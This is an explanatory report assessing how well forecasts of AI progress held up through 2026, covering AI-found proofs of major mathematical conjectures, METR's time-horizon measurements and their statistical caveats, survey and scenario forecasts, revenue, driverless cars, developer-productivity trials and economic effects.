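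On 20 November 2026, the same day the work on fluids was released, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Anthropic's Claude had found. Alpöge guided the approach at first but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean community certified it the next day after several independent checks, and a version of 76,000 lines followed on 25 November. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician who ran separate computer checks, confirmed in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) that the work also proves a broader form of the hypothesis covering a family of related functions.

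Three days after Alpöge's release, first Anthropic and then OpenAI published AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a statement about how much arithmetic certain calculations need. For a square table of numbers with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, both are sums of a huge number of products and differ only in the signs.

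The signs greatly affect how much computation is needed. Subtracting rows from one another gives the determinant of a 20-by-20 table in a few thousand steps, and doubling the table's width multiplies the work by about eight. This method doesn't work for the permanent. A standard method for the permanent takes about 20 million steps for a 20-by-20 table and about two million times as many for a 40-by-40 one. Since the late 1970s, researchers had suspected that no fast method exists. The new proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications must grow faster than any fixed power of the table's width. Scott Aaronson noted in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) that both proofs have versions in Lean.

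VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic relative of P versus NP, the Millennium problem of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. P versus NP is still open, and VP ≠ VNP is not itself a Millennium problem.

### What the forecasters were asked

Forecasts about open problems differed in what they required of AI. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, AI had to take a list of long-standing open problems, such as the Millennium problems, and "solve one without more input from humans" (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). LEAP's question required only substantial help from AI (Forecasting Research Institute, *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*). Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) set the strictest conditions.

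| Forecast | What had to happen | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | AI becomes able to solve a long-standing open problem without further human input | 50% by about 2054 |
| Metaculus, as of June 2026 | An AI working independently settles a Millennium problem, and a peer-reviewed journal publishes the proof | 50% by December 2035 |
| LEAP experts, 2025 | AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium problem | 60% by 2040 |
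| Todd | AI solves a problem of this kind | 7% by December 2027 |

The events of 2026 clearly meet LEAP's condition. Under the AI Impacts wording, the Navier–Stokes proof counts if OpenAI's account is right, though a strict reader might object if the method came from Buckmaster and Alpöge. The Riemann proof fits less well because of Alpöge's guidance. But the survey question was only when a leading laboratory *could* do such a thing within a year of deciding to, so a success in September 2026 suggests that AI had reached the milestone somewhat earlier.

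The Metaculus question stays open until a journal publishes a suitable proof. The prizes will also take time. MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems* lists the Riemann hypothesis as mathematically solved, but the Clay Institute listed it as "active" on 23 November.

A median forecast doesn't show how much probability the forecasters gave to the early years, so the 28-year gap between forecast and event doesn't by itself make this a worse miss than the earlier ones. Suppose the AI researchers thought a solution was equally likely in every year until one came. A 50% chance over about 30 years then implies 2.3% a year, or about 4% by September 2026. LEAP's 60% over 15 years implies about 6% a year. Researchers who expected AI to improve gradually would have given the first years even less. These probabilities are very low, but similar to those the tournament gave to olympiad gold. However, a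 single lucky breakthrough would not explain 2026, because a second Millennium problem was solved only ten weeks after the first.

The researchers' estimates had not been moving in the right direction, either. In the 2023 survey the estimate was 27 years, or about 2050, so it seems to have moved about four years later during 2024. That shift may mean nothing, because the wording of such questions affects the answers a good deal, but it doesn't show that researchers expected the progress that followed.

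Some people expected more. A quarter of the LEAP experts gave at least an 81% chance by 2040, while another quarter gave less than 30%. According to LEAP, those with high forecasts cited a January 2025 remark from Google DeepMind that it was close to solving Navier–Stokes. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few who predicted the progress in mathematics. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

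### Solving problems and understanding them

*The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026) traces the surprise to expectations much older than any of these surveys. Aaronson recalls that twenty years ago, people who doubted that AI would take over the world said there would be plenty of warning signs first, and that the time to panic would be when AI solved the Millennium problems. Even his most sceptical colleagues in computer science would have agreed. Aaronson objects to people who now say that nobody ever doubted AI could do it, and who then name some further achievement as the real test.

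Others accept the proofs but question their value. On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They agreed that AI can now solve major problems, but objected that companies were racing to solve famous ones as a benchmark. They argued that this harms the field because solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

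The proxy used to work because mathematicians generally had to invent new concepts to settle a hard question, and others could then explain, teach and use those concepts elsewhere. According to Brune and van Erven, Terence Tao, one of the 25 medallists, contrasts that era of "proof scarcity" with the present "proof abundance", in which finding a proof no longer guarantees that anyone has learned much. Nobody will read 17 million lines of Lean to find out why the Riemann hypothesis is true. The shorter version is a start, but a proof that a computer accepts can still leave people without an explanation they can use.

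This objection doesn't make the forecasts more accurate, because they were about when AI would solve problems, not whether anyone would understand the solutions. It does bear on what else AI can do. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), by another mathematician, describes discovering concepts as the creative core of mathematics. A question in the AI Impacts survey came closer to this by asking when AI would routinely prove theorems worthy of top journals, *including* deciding which theorems to prove. In 2023, the answer was 22 years.

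In January 2026, Planned Obsolescence gave AI about a 20% chance of writing, from scratch, a paper fit for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science that year. By August, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with formally checked proofs, and Planned Obsolescence judged the prediction beaten "in spirit". Several readers disagreed because they thought AI could do the mathematics but could not yet explain it well enough to write the paper.

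A newer test, First Proof, avoids famous problems. Mathematicians submit statements from their own unpublished research, along with proofs, and AI systems get one attempt to prove each statement. *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026) calls First Proof probably the most complete picture available to research mathematicians, but the test has not run long enough to show a trend.

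## Software, and the length of task that AI can finish

The Berkeley non-profit METR measures the length of software tasks by how long they take a skilled person, whereas mathematics has no common unit for comparing an olympiad problem with an open research problem. An AI's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. The best models had a horizon of about one hour in March 2025, and public models reached up to 27 hours in November 2026.

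Unlike a percentage score, which stops at 100, a time horizon has no upper limit, so in principle it can keep distinguishing between models after other benchmarks have saturated. But METR has to keep adding longer tasks, which are slow and expensive to time.

### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. The shortest tasks, such as picking the shell script out of four file names, take a few seconds. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. A 56-minute task is to work out from examples how one data format maps onto another, then write a program to convert it. One eight-hour task is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30.

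METR first measures how long each task takes people. It hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times on each task. If one engineer needs 30 minutes and another needs 120, the geometric mean is √(30 × 120), or 60 minutes. The original study used more than 800 attempts and 2,529 hours of human work. The researchers had no usable times for 21 tasks, so they estimated those lengths themselves.

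Each model then attempts each task about eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes people time t. Each model has its own fitted values of h and β. The formula gives 50% when t equals h, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The parameter β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

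A model with an h of 60 minutes and a β of 1 should complete 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks, so its 80% time horizon is 15 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) expresses this gap as a delay. If horizons double every seven months, a task that AI can do 50% of the time today will reach 80% in about 14 months. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the delay is about seven months.

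A time horizon measures task difficulty, though the name leads many people to think it measures how long an AI can run unattended. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, as METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. An AI's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean even odds on each one. METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

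The parts of a long task must also depend on one another. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. Its typical example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

### How fast the horizon has grown

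The estimates for the first four models below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January 2026 revision. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is a later METR measurement, which Cotra discusses in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
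| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

In 2025 Kwa and colleagues found that the length of task that AI can finish had doubled about every seven months since 2019, when GPT-2 managed tasks of about two seconds. The January 2026 revision, which used 228 tasks, gave a doubling time of 4.3 months. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, put it at about 3.6 months.

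These figures overstate how much the pace changed between the first two reports, because the seven-month doubling time covers 2019 to 2025 and the 4.3-month one covers only the period since 2023. Over the whole period, the doubling time was about 196 days on both sets of tasks. Since 2023, it was 165 days on the old tasks and 131 on the new ones. So about half of the drop from 196 to 131 days comes from leaving out the early years, and the other half mainly from changing the tasks. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Still, growth since 2023 was faster than the long-run average on both sets.

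A check with just two points gives a similar result. November 2026 is 20 months after March 2025. If task length had doubled every seven months from one hour, it would have reached about 7 hours (2^(20/7)) by then. Reaching 27 hours takes 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. The comparison is rough because METR measured the 27 hours on new, harder tasks. A 3.6-month doubling time would have given 47 hours over the same 20 months, but a trend fitted to many models doesn't have to match any particular pair of them exactly.

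Extending the seven-month trend in early 2025 would therefore have given a forecast nearly four times too short. In the same research, Kwa and colleagues calculated that the models of 2024 alone implied a doubling every 143 days, a rate that would have produced a horizon of 19 hours by November 2026. But one year of models is weak evidence for abandoning a six-year trend, and they used the long-run trend to project that AI would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months from 27 hours, it will reach 167 hours around September 2027.

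### Forecasts of the time horizon

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who writes Planned Obsolescence and now works at METR, forecast the longest time horizon that AI would reach by the end of the year. The longest measured at that point was about five hours. Horizons had been doubling slightly less than twice a year, and at that rate the longest would be a little under 20 hours by December. Cotra forecast 24 hours because growth might have sped up, and gave a 60% chance of a result between about 15 and 40 hours.

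Seven weeks later Cotra withdrew the forecast as much too conservative. Opus 4.6, released in February, already had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. It solved 14 of 19 software tasks that METR thought would take people more than eight hours, though it solved only four of them reliably. Agents had also built a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months, although these came with unusually exact specifications. Her new guess was a horizon of over 100 hours by the end of the year, if one that long could be measured.

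So far, the January forecast she withdrew has been more accurate than its March replacement. November's figure of 27 hours is slightly above the January median and well within the range. The comparison is imperfect because the March guess concerned tasks like those in METR's old set, and six weeks of the year remained. But the episode shows how easily a forecaster can overcorrect after one surprising model, particularly when the interval around that model's result runs from 5.3 to 66 hours.

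Cotra also doubted that the measure would stay meaningful for much longer tasks. Several people can't usefully share the debugging of one failed test, because each step depends on the last. A month-long project is easier to split, so a team might finish it sooner than one person would. If every long project could be divided into shorter ones, AI agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could work on projects of any size, with some agents managing others. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, since dividing a six-month project so that nobody needs to understand the whole might take two months. One of her colleagues has proposed measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need, rather than how long one person would.

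In a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, LEAP's forecasters predicted a stricter measure, the longest *80%* time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median forecast was 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. That was above the public's median and 18 minutes short of the experts', with more than seven months left in the year.

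The experts' median is almost exactly what the old trend implied. Starting from 1.5 hours, a seven-month doubling time gives 3.4 hours by the end of December. The 4.3-month doubling time that METR had published in January gives 5.8 hours. Some panellists may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, but as a group they forecast as if the faster growth since 2023 would not last.

The panel was further off on LiveCodeBench Pro, where a model reached the experts' median forecast for 2030 about five years early. The two results are closely related evidence, because both tests consist of programming work that a computer can mark.

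### Uncertainty about the longest tasks

In METR's January 2026 task set, only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had human completion times. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the lengths across all 228 tasks are experts' estimates. In March 2026, a METR analyst compared estimates with actual times on tasks that had both, and found that 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the actual time.

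Errors of that size matter most for the best models. The longest estimates of task length tend to be too high, so a model that solves those tasks looks better than it is. The METR analyst thought correcting for this might lower the leading models' 50% horizons by around 30%, but couldn't rule out anything from no change to a 60% cut.

People's failures have the opposite effect. METR averages only successful attempts, so a task that most people fail can look shorter than it is. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%.

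Most of these errors hardly affect the rate of growth. If every task length were overestimated by a factor of two, every model's horizon would be too, and the doubling time would stay the same. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, a systematic error in human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The doubling time could still be distorted if METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest engineers, because the long tasks would then look too short compared with the easy ones. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

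If the long tasks in a set happen to be unusually easy, they also inflate the measured horizon of every model tested on it, so Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of the trend more than the horizon of any single model. That reasoning weakens once the best models solve nearly every task. The January set had no task longer than 30 hours, and in May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours on it were unreliable. The 27-hour result comes from the newer tasks.

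The choice of curve also affects the estimated horizons, and can lower one when a model's results improve. The METR analyst changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, and its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The real model had failed a few very easy tasks, and the formula can fit such failures only with a shallow curve, which also predicts more success on very long tasks. Without those failures, the curve became steeper, and the 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. Other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

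Leaked answers could in theory inflate the results too, since about 15% of the tasks are public. Excluding those tasks barely changed most models' horizons but cut Opus 4.6's from 12 hours to just over 7. Nearly all of that drop came from a few machine learning tasks where Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 is strong on similar optimisation problems elsewhere. The analyst therefore took the drop as a sign of how much a handful of tasks can change the estimate.

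Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, raise a different problem. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty for AI. They estimated this relationship from the data instead, and found that between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are barely harder for AI than shorter ones. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

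GPT-4's horizon was 3.5 minutes, and some of the growth over the next two years took models across the flat stretch. That part of the growth represents less improvement than it appears to on the chart. The flat stretch cannot explain the growth since March 2025, all of which took place above 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the measured horizons have grown exponentially.

### Familiarity with a project, and judgement

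METR's tasks, unlike most paid work, are self-contained, so that people and AI can both start without background knowledge. Kwa and colleagues also tested some real repairs to METR's own software and found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. The AI agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times but lower than the maintainers' times would predict.

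If the same ratio applied to the newest models, a 27-hour horizon would correspond to 1.5 to 5.4 hours of work for somebody who already knows the project. This is only a rough guide, because the ratio comes from a small set of repairs in one organisation. But it means that a "27-hour task" is closer to a new freelancer's first few days than to three days of an experienced employee's time.

Real work is also messier: it may lack clear feedback, or require someone to look for information that nobody has mentioned. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 such features and found that models did worse on messy tasks than on tidy ones of the same length. But success rates on both kinds had risen at a similar pace, with no sign of a plateau on the messier ones.

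The gap may be largest for work that depends on judgement. Reinforcement learning needs a score, which is easy to provide when a program either passes its tests or fails them. The choice of a research direction can't be scored this way, or can be scored only months later. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in AI progress and found one on three measures, mostly about programming and mathematics. It cautioned that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks that can't be checked automatically.

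METR's November update tested this kind of work by asking models to design new AI evaluations. METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR rated the evaluation designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier models had been "clearly below the bar". Judgement is improving, but a panel's ratings can't be used to calculate a doubling time as task lengths can, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

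### Data from inside OpenAI and Google

In autumn 2026 OpenAI and Google published figures on how well their models handle work that employees give them. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from these figures that METR's chart badly misrepresents what AI can do. Naam calculates that, at 80% success, benchmarks imply time horizons for the companies' models that are 33 times as long as OpenAI observed internally and 41 times as long as Google did. For the best model available on 1 September, the benchmark-based horizon was 26.7 hours, which Naam puts at 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

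Those ratios, however, compare the companies' data with an extrapolation rather than a METR measurement. The 80% horizon of 26.7 hours comes from a formula that converts a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, into a time horizon. METR's own result in May, for the early version of Mythos Preview, was 3 hours 6 minutes. That is still about 15 times as long as OpenAI's 12 minutes, though the two figures are for different companies' models.

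Familiarity with the work could explain much of it. If the companies measured tasks by how long their own staff would need, the 5-to-18-fold difference between contractors and maintainers is about the right size to explain it. Naam also responds to critics who point out that some of the work may be impossible. If nobody could complete 15% of the tasks as assigned, a model would have to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and its 80% horizon would be very short however capable it was. METR removes broken tasks from its set, but nobody screens office work this way before assigning it.

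Critics also reply that Anthropic may be well ahead of both companies. Outsiders can't easily check, because Anthropic has published less detailed data and redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Naam's point about growth is harder to answer. Between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly than in either the extended METR trend or *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress. Missing context can't explain the slower growth if it shortens every model's horizon by the same factor, because the doubling time wouldn't change. The result also conflicts with Kwa and colleagues' finding that performance improved at a similar pace on messy and tidy tasks, although their messy tasks were still benchmark tasks with automatic scoring. Employees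 may be handing over harder work as the models improve, which would hold down the measured success rate. Four months of data from one company aren't enough to distinguish this effect from a real difference in the pace of progress.

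## Forecasts that were accurate or too optimistic

### A survey of predictions for 2025

Steinhardt's and the Metaculus crowd's forecasts came close to the actual 2023 scores on MATH and MMLU, and a much larger group's forecasts for 2025 were about as accurate on most benchmarks. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, 421 people answered an AI Digest survey that asked them to predict the best scores on five benchmarks at the end of 2025, along with some of AI's wider effects. AI Digest recruited them through Twitter, a mailing list and personal networks, according to its *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025).

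They were unrepresentative of AI researchers, and even more so of the public. Epoch AI reports that 73% had some professional or academic experience of AI, of whom four-fifths had five years or less. Ninety per cent expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2040. Three-quarters put the chance of this ending extremely badly, such as in human extinction, above 10%.

| Benchmark | Task | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
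|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to real Python software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Problems from professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a desktop computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Research-level mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

On RE-Bench, the code a model starts with scores 0 and a strong human solution scores 1. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.13, but on only five of the seven tasks. Nobody had published scores for two strong rivals, so the true record may have been higher.

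The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks. OpenAI announced o3 about three weeks into the survey, and o3's 24% on FrontierMath was already above the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who responded before the announcement. The overall median was accurate because later respondents had seen o3's score.

The forecasts were least accurate on Cybench. Some respondents said the problems looked hard, but they did not extrapolate the existing trend. Others expected companies not to publish high scores, since a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. AI Digest had also told all respondents that the record was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45%.

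Respondents' forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high. They reasoned that companies train hard for this benchmark and that scores tend to climb quickly once they start rising. Both points were true, and Epoch AI is unsure why the record stopped at 81%. Together, the models it has tested had solved 87% of the problems, so even a single model that solved all of those would have scored slightly below the forecast.

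### Revenue

The respondents' revenue forecasts were much less accurate. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue (one month's revenue times 12) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure. AI Digest's figures added up to $4.7 billion, but the OpenAI part dated from August 2024, and the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The forecast of $16 billion implied growth by a factor of 3.4 from the lower figure. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, so the outdated figure explains around 40% of the shortfall. The rest came from underestimating growth, since revenue grew by a factor of 4.8.

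Cotra, who came third in the survey, made the same mistake. She forecast $17 billion and overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. As Planned Obsolescence points out, this is the opposite of the usual view that people underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate how useful AI will be. For December 2026 her median is $110 billion, and she gives a 60% chance that the figure will be between $60 billion and $300 billion.

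Respondents also expected the public to worry more. They predicted that 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, up from about 0.4%, and the figure reached only about 0.6%. But they gave just a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risks from "medium" to "high". Epoch AI counts that as having happened, because GPT-5.2 seems to give meaningful help to people with only basic training. (OpenAI had replaced its rating system in April 2025, and AI Digest at first expected to leave the question unresolved.)

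### AI 2027

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over all programming at a leading company early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. Many people thought this absurdly fast, so the scenario is a useful upper benchmark for the pace of progress.

In February 2026 the group graded its own predictions for 2025, and put progress on the measurable ones at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. These are some of the comparisons in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026):

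| Quantity | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

Computing power mostly kept up with the forecast, though the group thinks no company had done a training run much larger than the one for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. AI's speed-up of AI research was well behind the forecast. The group now thinks this was mainly because it had overestimated that speed-up at the start of the scenario.

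The grade for time horizons depends on the forecast used. METR's 80% horizon had grown 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the group's model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve on the group's published chart, which contained an error.

To combine such different quantities, the group gives each prediction a pace, where 1 means that events moved as fast as the scenario predicted and 0.5 means that they moved half as fast. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out. The scenario predicted that it would reach $500 billion in two months, but it took about six, which is a pace of roughly a third.

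Because seven of its 15 predictions were about computing power, the group averages the predictions within each category, then averages the categories. Suppose those seven were all on pace and the other eight, spread evenly over four categories, moved at half the predicted pace. A plain average would be 73%, but the average of the five categories would be 60%. With the real figures, the plain average is 75% and the median is 84%. Averaging by category is reasonable, since what matters most is how capable AI becomes with a given amount of computing power, but it lowers the result by about ten points.

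By August the estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026). Some of the rise came from dropping the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025 rather than from faster AI progress, since SWE-bench Verified had been among the slowest. The largest miss was now public concern about AI, which had hardly changed in the poll they used. One reply to readers' comments on the update suggested leaving this measure out, since public awareness doesn't affect how fast AI improves. The scenario's section on China was also wrong, because the government has not merged the country's AI projects into one.

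During 2025, three of the scenario's authors moved towards the view of forecasters at the company FutureSearch, who had expected superhuman programmers to arrive later than in the scenario because of research bottlenecks, companies' commercial priorities and government intervention. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains that two of them had moved back by April 2026, partly because AI agents were improving at programming faster than they had expected. In November the group judged one part of the scenario, the acceleration of AI progress by AI itself, to be five months ahead of schedule (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*).

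### Driverless cars and radiologists

In September 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use driverless cars within five years. Google's project became Waymo, which opened its first fully driverless service to the public in the Phoenix area in 2020.

The service has since grown quickly. In September 2026 Waymo opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing it to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). That month it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California, or about 357,000 a week (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Nearly half of its miles there carry no passenger, so the business still needs to improve. But Brin was right that the technology would work, even though he got the date wrong.

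Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better within five years. But the number of radiologists in the United States rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024. Researchers project a further 25.7% rise by 2055, and the country still has too few radiologists. In August 2026, AI Forecast Ledger, a website that grades well-known predictions, confirmed its verdict of "missed" on Hinton's forecast.

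That verdict is based on employment, but Hinton's prediction was about skill at reading scans. AI could do that better than people without replacing radiologists, who also choose tests, perform procedures and talk to patients and other doctors. Either way, his advice was bad, because a hospital that had followed it would now be short of staff.

### Company leaders' dates

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. AI Forecast Ledger marks this as missed. Amodei didn't specify whose code he meant, and the share written by AI differs greatly between an AI company and a bank. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that AI was by then writing most of Google DeepMind's production code, although a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. So at the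 companies that build AI, the prediction was about a year too early.

Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in January 2025 that AI agents might join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produce. AI Forecast Ledger counts that as a miss, along with Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* lists a 2025 remark by Musk that superintelligence might come that year and, if not, "next year for sure", meaning by the end of 2026.

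Only one of the five predictions that AI Forecast Ledger has settled came true, the one about olympiad gold. But the site selects the most prominent claims, which get attention because they are extreme. The State of AI Report, an annual review that ends with about ten predictions for the following year, provides a less selective record. Of its 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true, 13 were partly right and 23 were wrong. The predictions had no stated probabilities, so the record can't show whether the forecasters were overconfident. It does show that short-range predictions about AI succeed far more often than the famous failures suggest.

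### Image recognition under attack

Forecasters in the 2021 Hypermind contest expected too much progress on only one of its four benchmarks, adversarial CIFAR-10. It tests whether a model can identify objects of ten kinds, such as cats and lorries, in small pictures that an attacker has altered. The attacker may change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which a person would barely notice.

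The best models of 2021 managed this on about 66% of pictures, according to a leaderboard extract in *Auto-ART* (2026). The forecasters expected 70.4% by June 2022, but progress was slower. *AI Forecasting One Year In* notes that the result was still within the range they had thought possible, so the error was much smaller than the one on MATH.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the best model on the same leaderboard scored 75.28% in July 2026. That is a gain of about nine points in five years, while the best MATH score rose by 88 points in less than four. Making the model robust also reduced its accuracy on unaltered pictures, where it scored 93.6%, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model. The leaderboard's 98 models for this test all date from 2024 or earlier, so some of the slow progress may be due to declining interest in the problem.

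### A trial with software developers

In 2025 METR published a randomised trial of AI programming tools. Sixteen experienced developers worked through 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but the tasks took 19% longer when they could use it. Afterwards, they still believed AI had made them 20% faster.

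AI could help least in these conditions because the developers already knew the code. The maintainers of METR's own software had the same advantage, and they fixed problems far faster than outside contractors did.

The slowdown has since disappeared. In a later study, reported in February 2026, METR found that developers worked 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI. METR thinks those figures are too low, because people who found AI useful were less willing to join a study that might make them work without it. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated an average fourfold speed-up in coding.

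That last number is uncertain because it reflects how much faster Anthropic's staff feel, not a measurement. In the original trial, tasks took 1.19 times as long with AI, but the developers thought they took 0.8 times as long, so they overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. The same error would reduce a reported factor of four to 2.7, though nobody knows whether Anthropic's staff misjudge their speed by a similar amount.

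### GDP and jobs

Most economists had not expected AI to change national statistics by now. Goldman Sachs, one of the optimists, said in 2023 that AI might begin to measurably boost American GDP in 2027. Daron Acemoglu of MIT, a sceptic, estimated in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years.

So far, AI's economic effects are small. The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centres has raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the accompanying stock-market boom. Most of that increase is spending on AI rather than output from using it, and Furman calls the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large". This evidence is consistent with both economists' forecasts, so it's too early to tell which is more accurate.

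Large job losses have not followed the gains in benchmark scores either. Some AI Digest respondents expected job market disruption to make AI a leading public concern during 2025, but Epoch AI found that this had not really happened.

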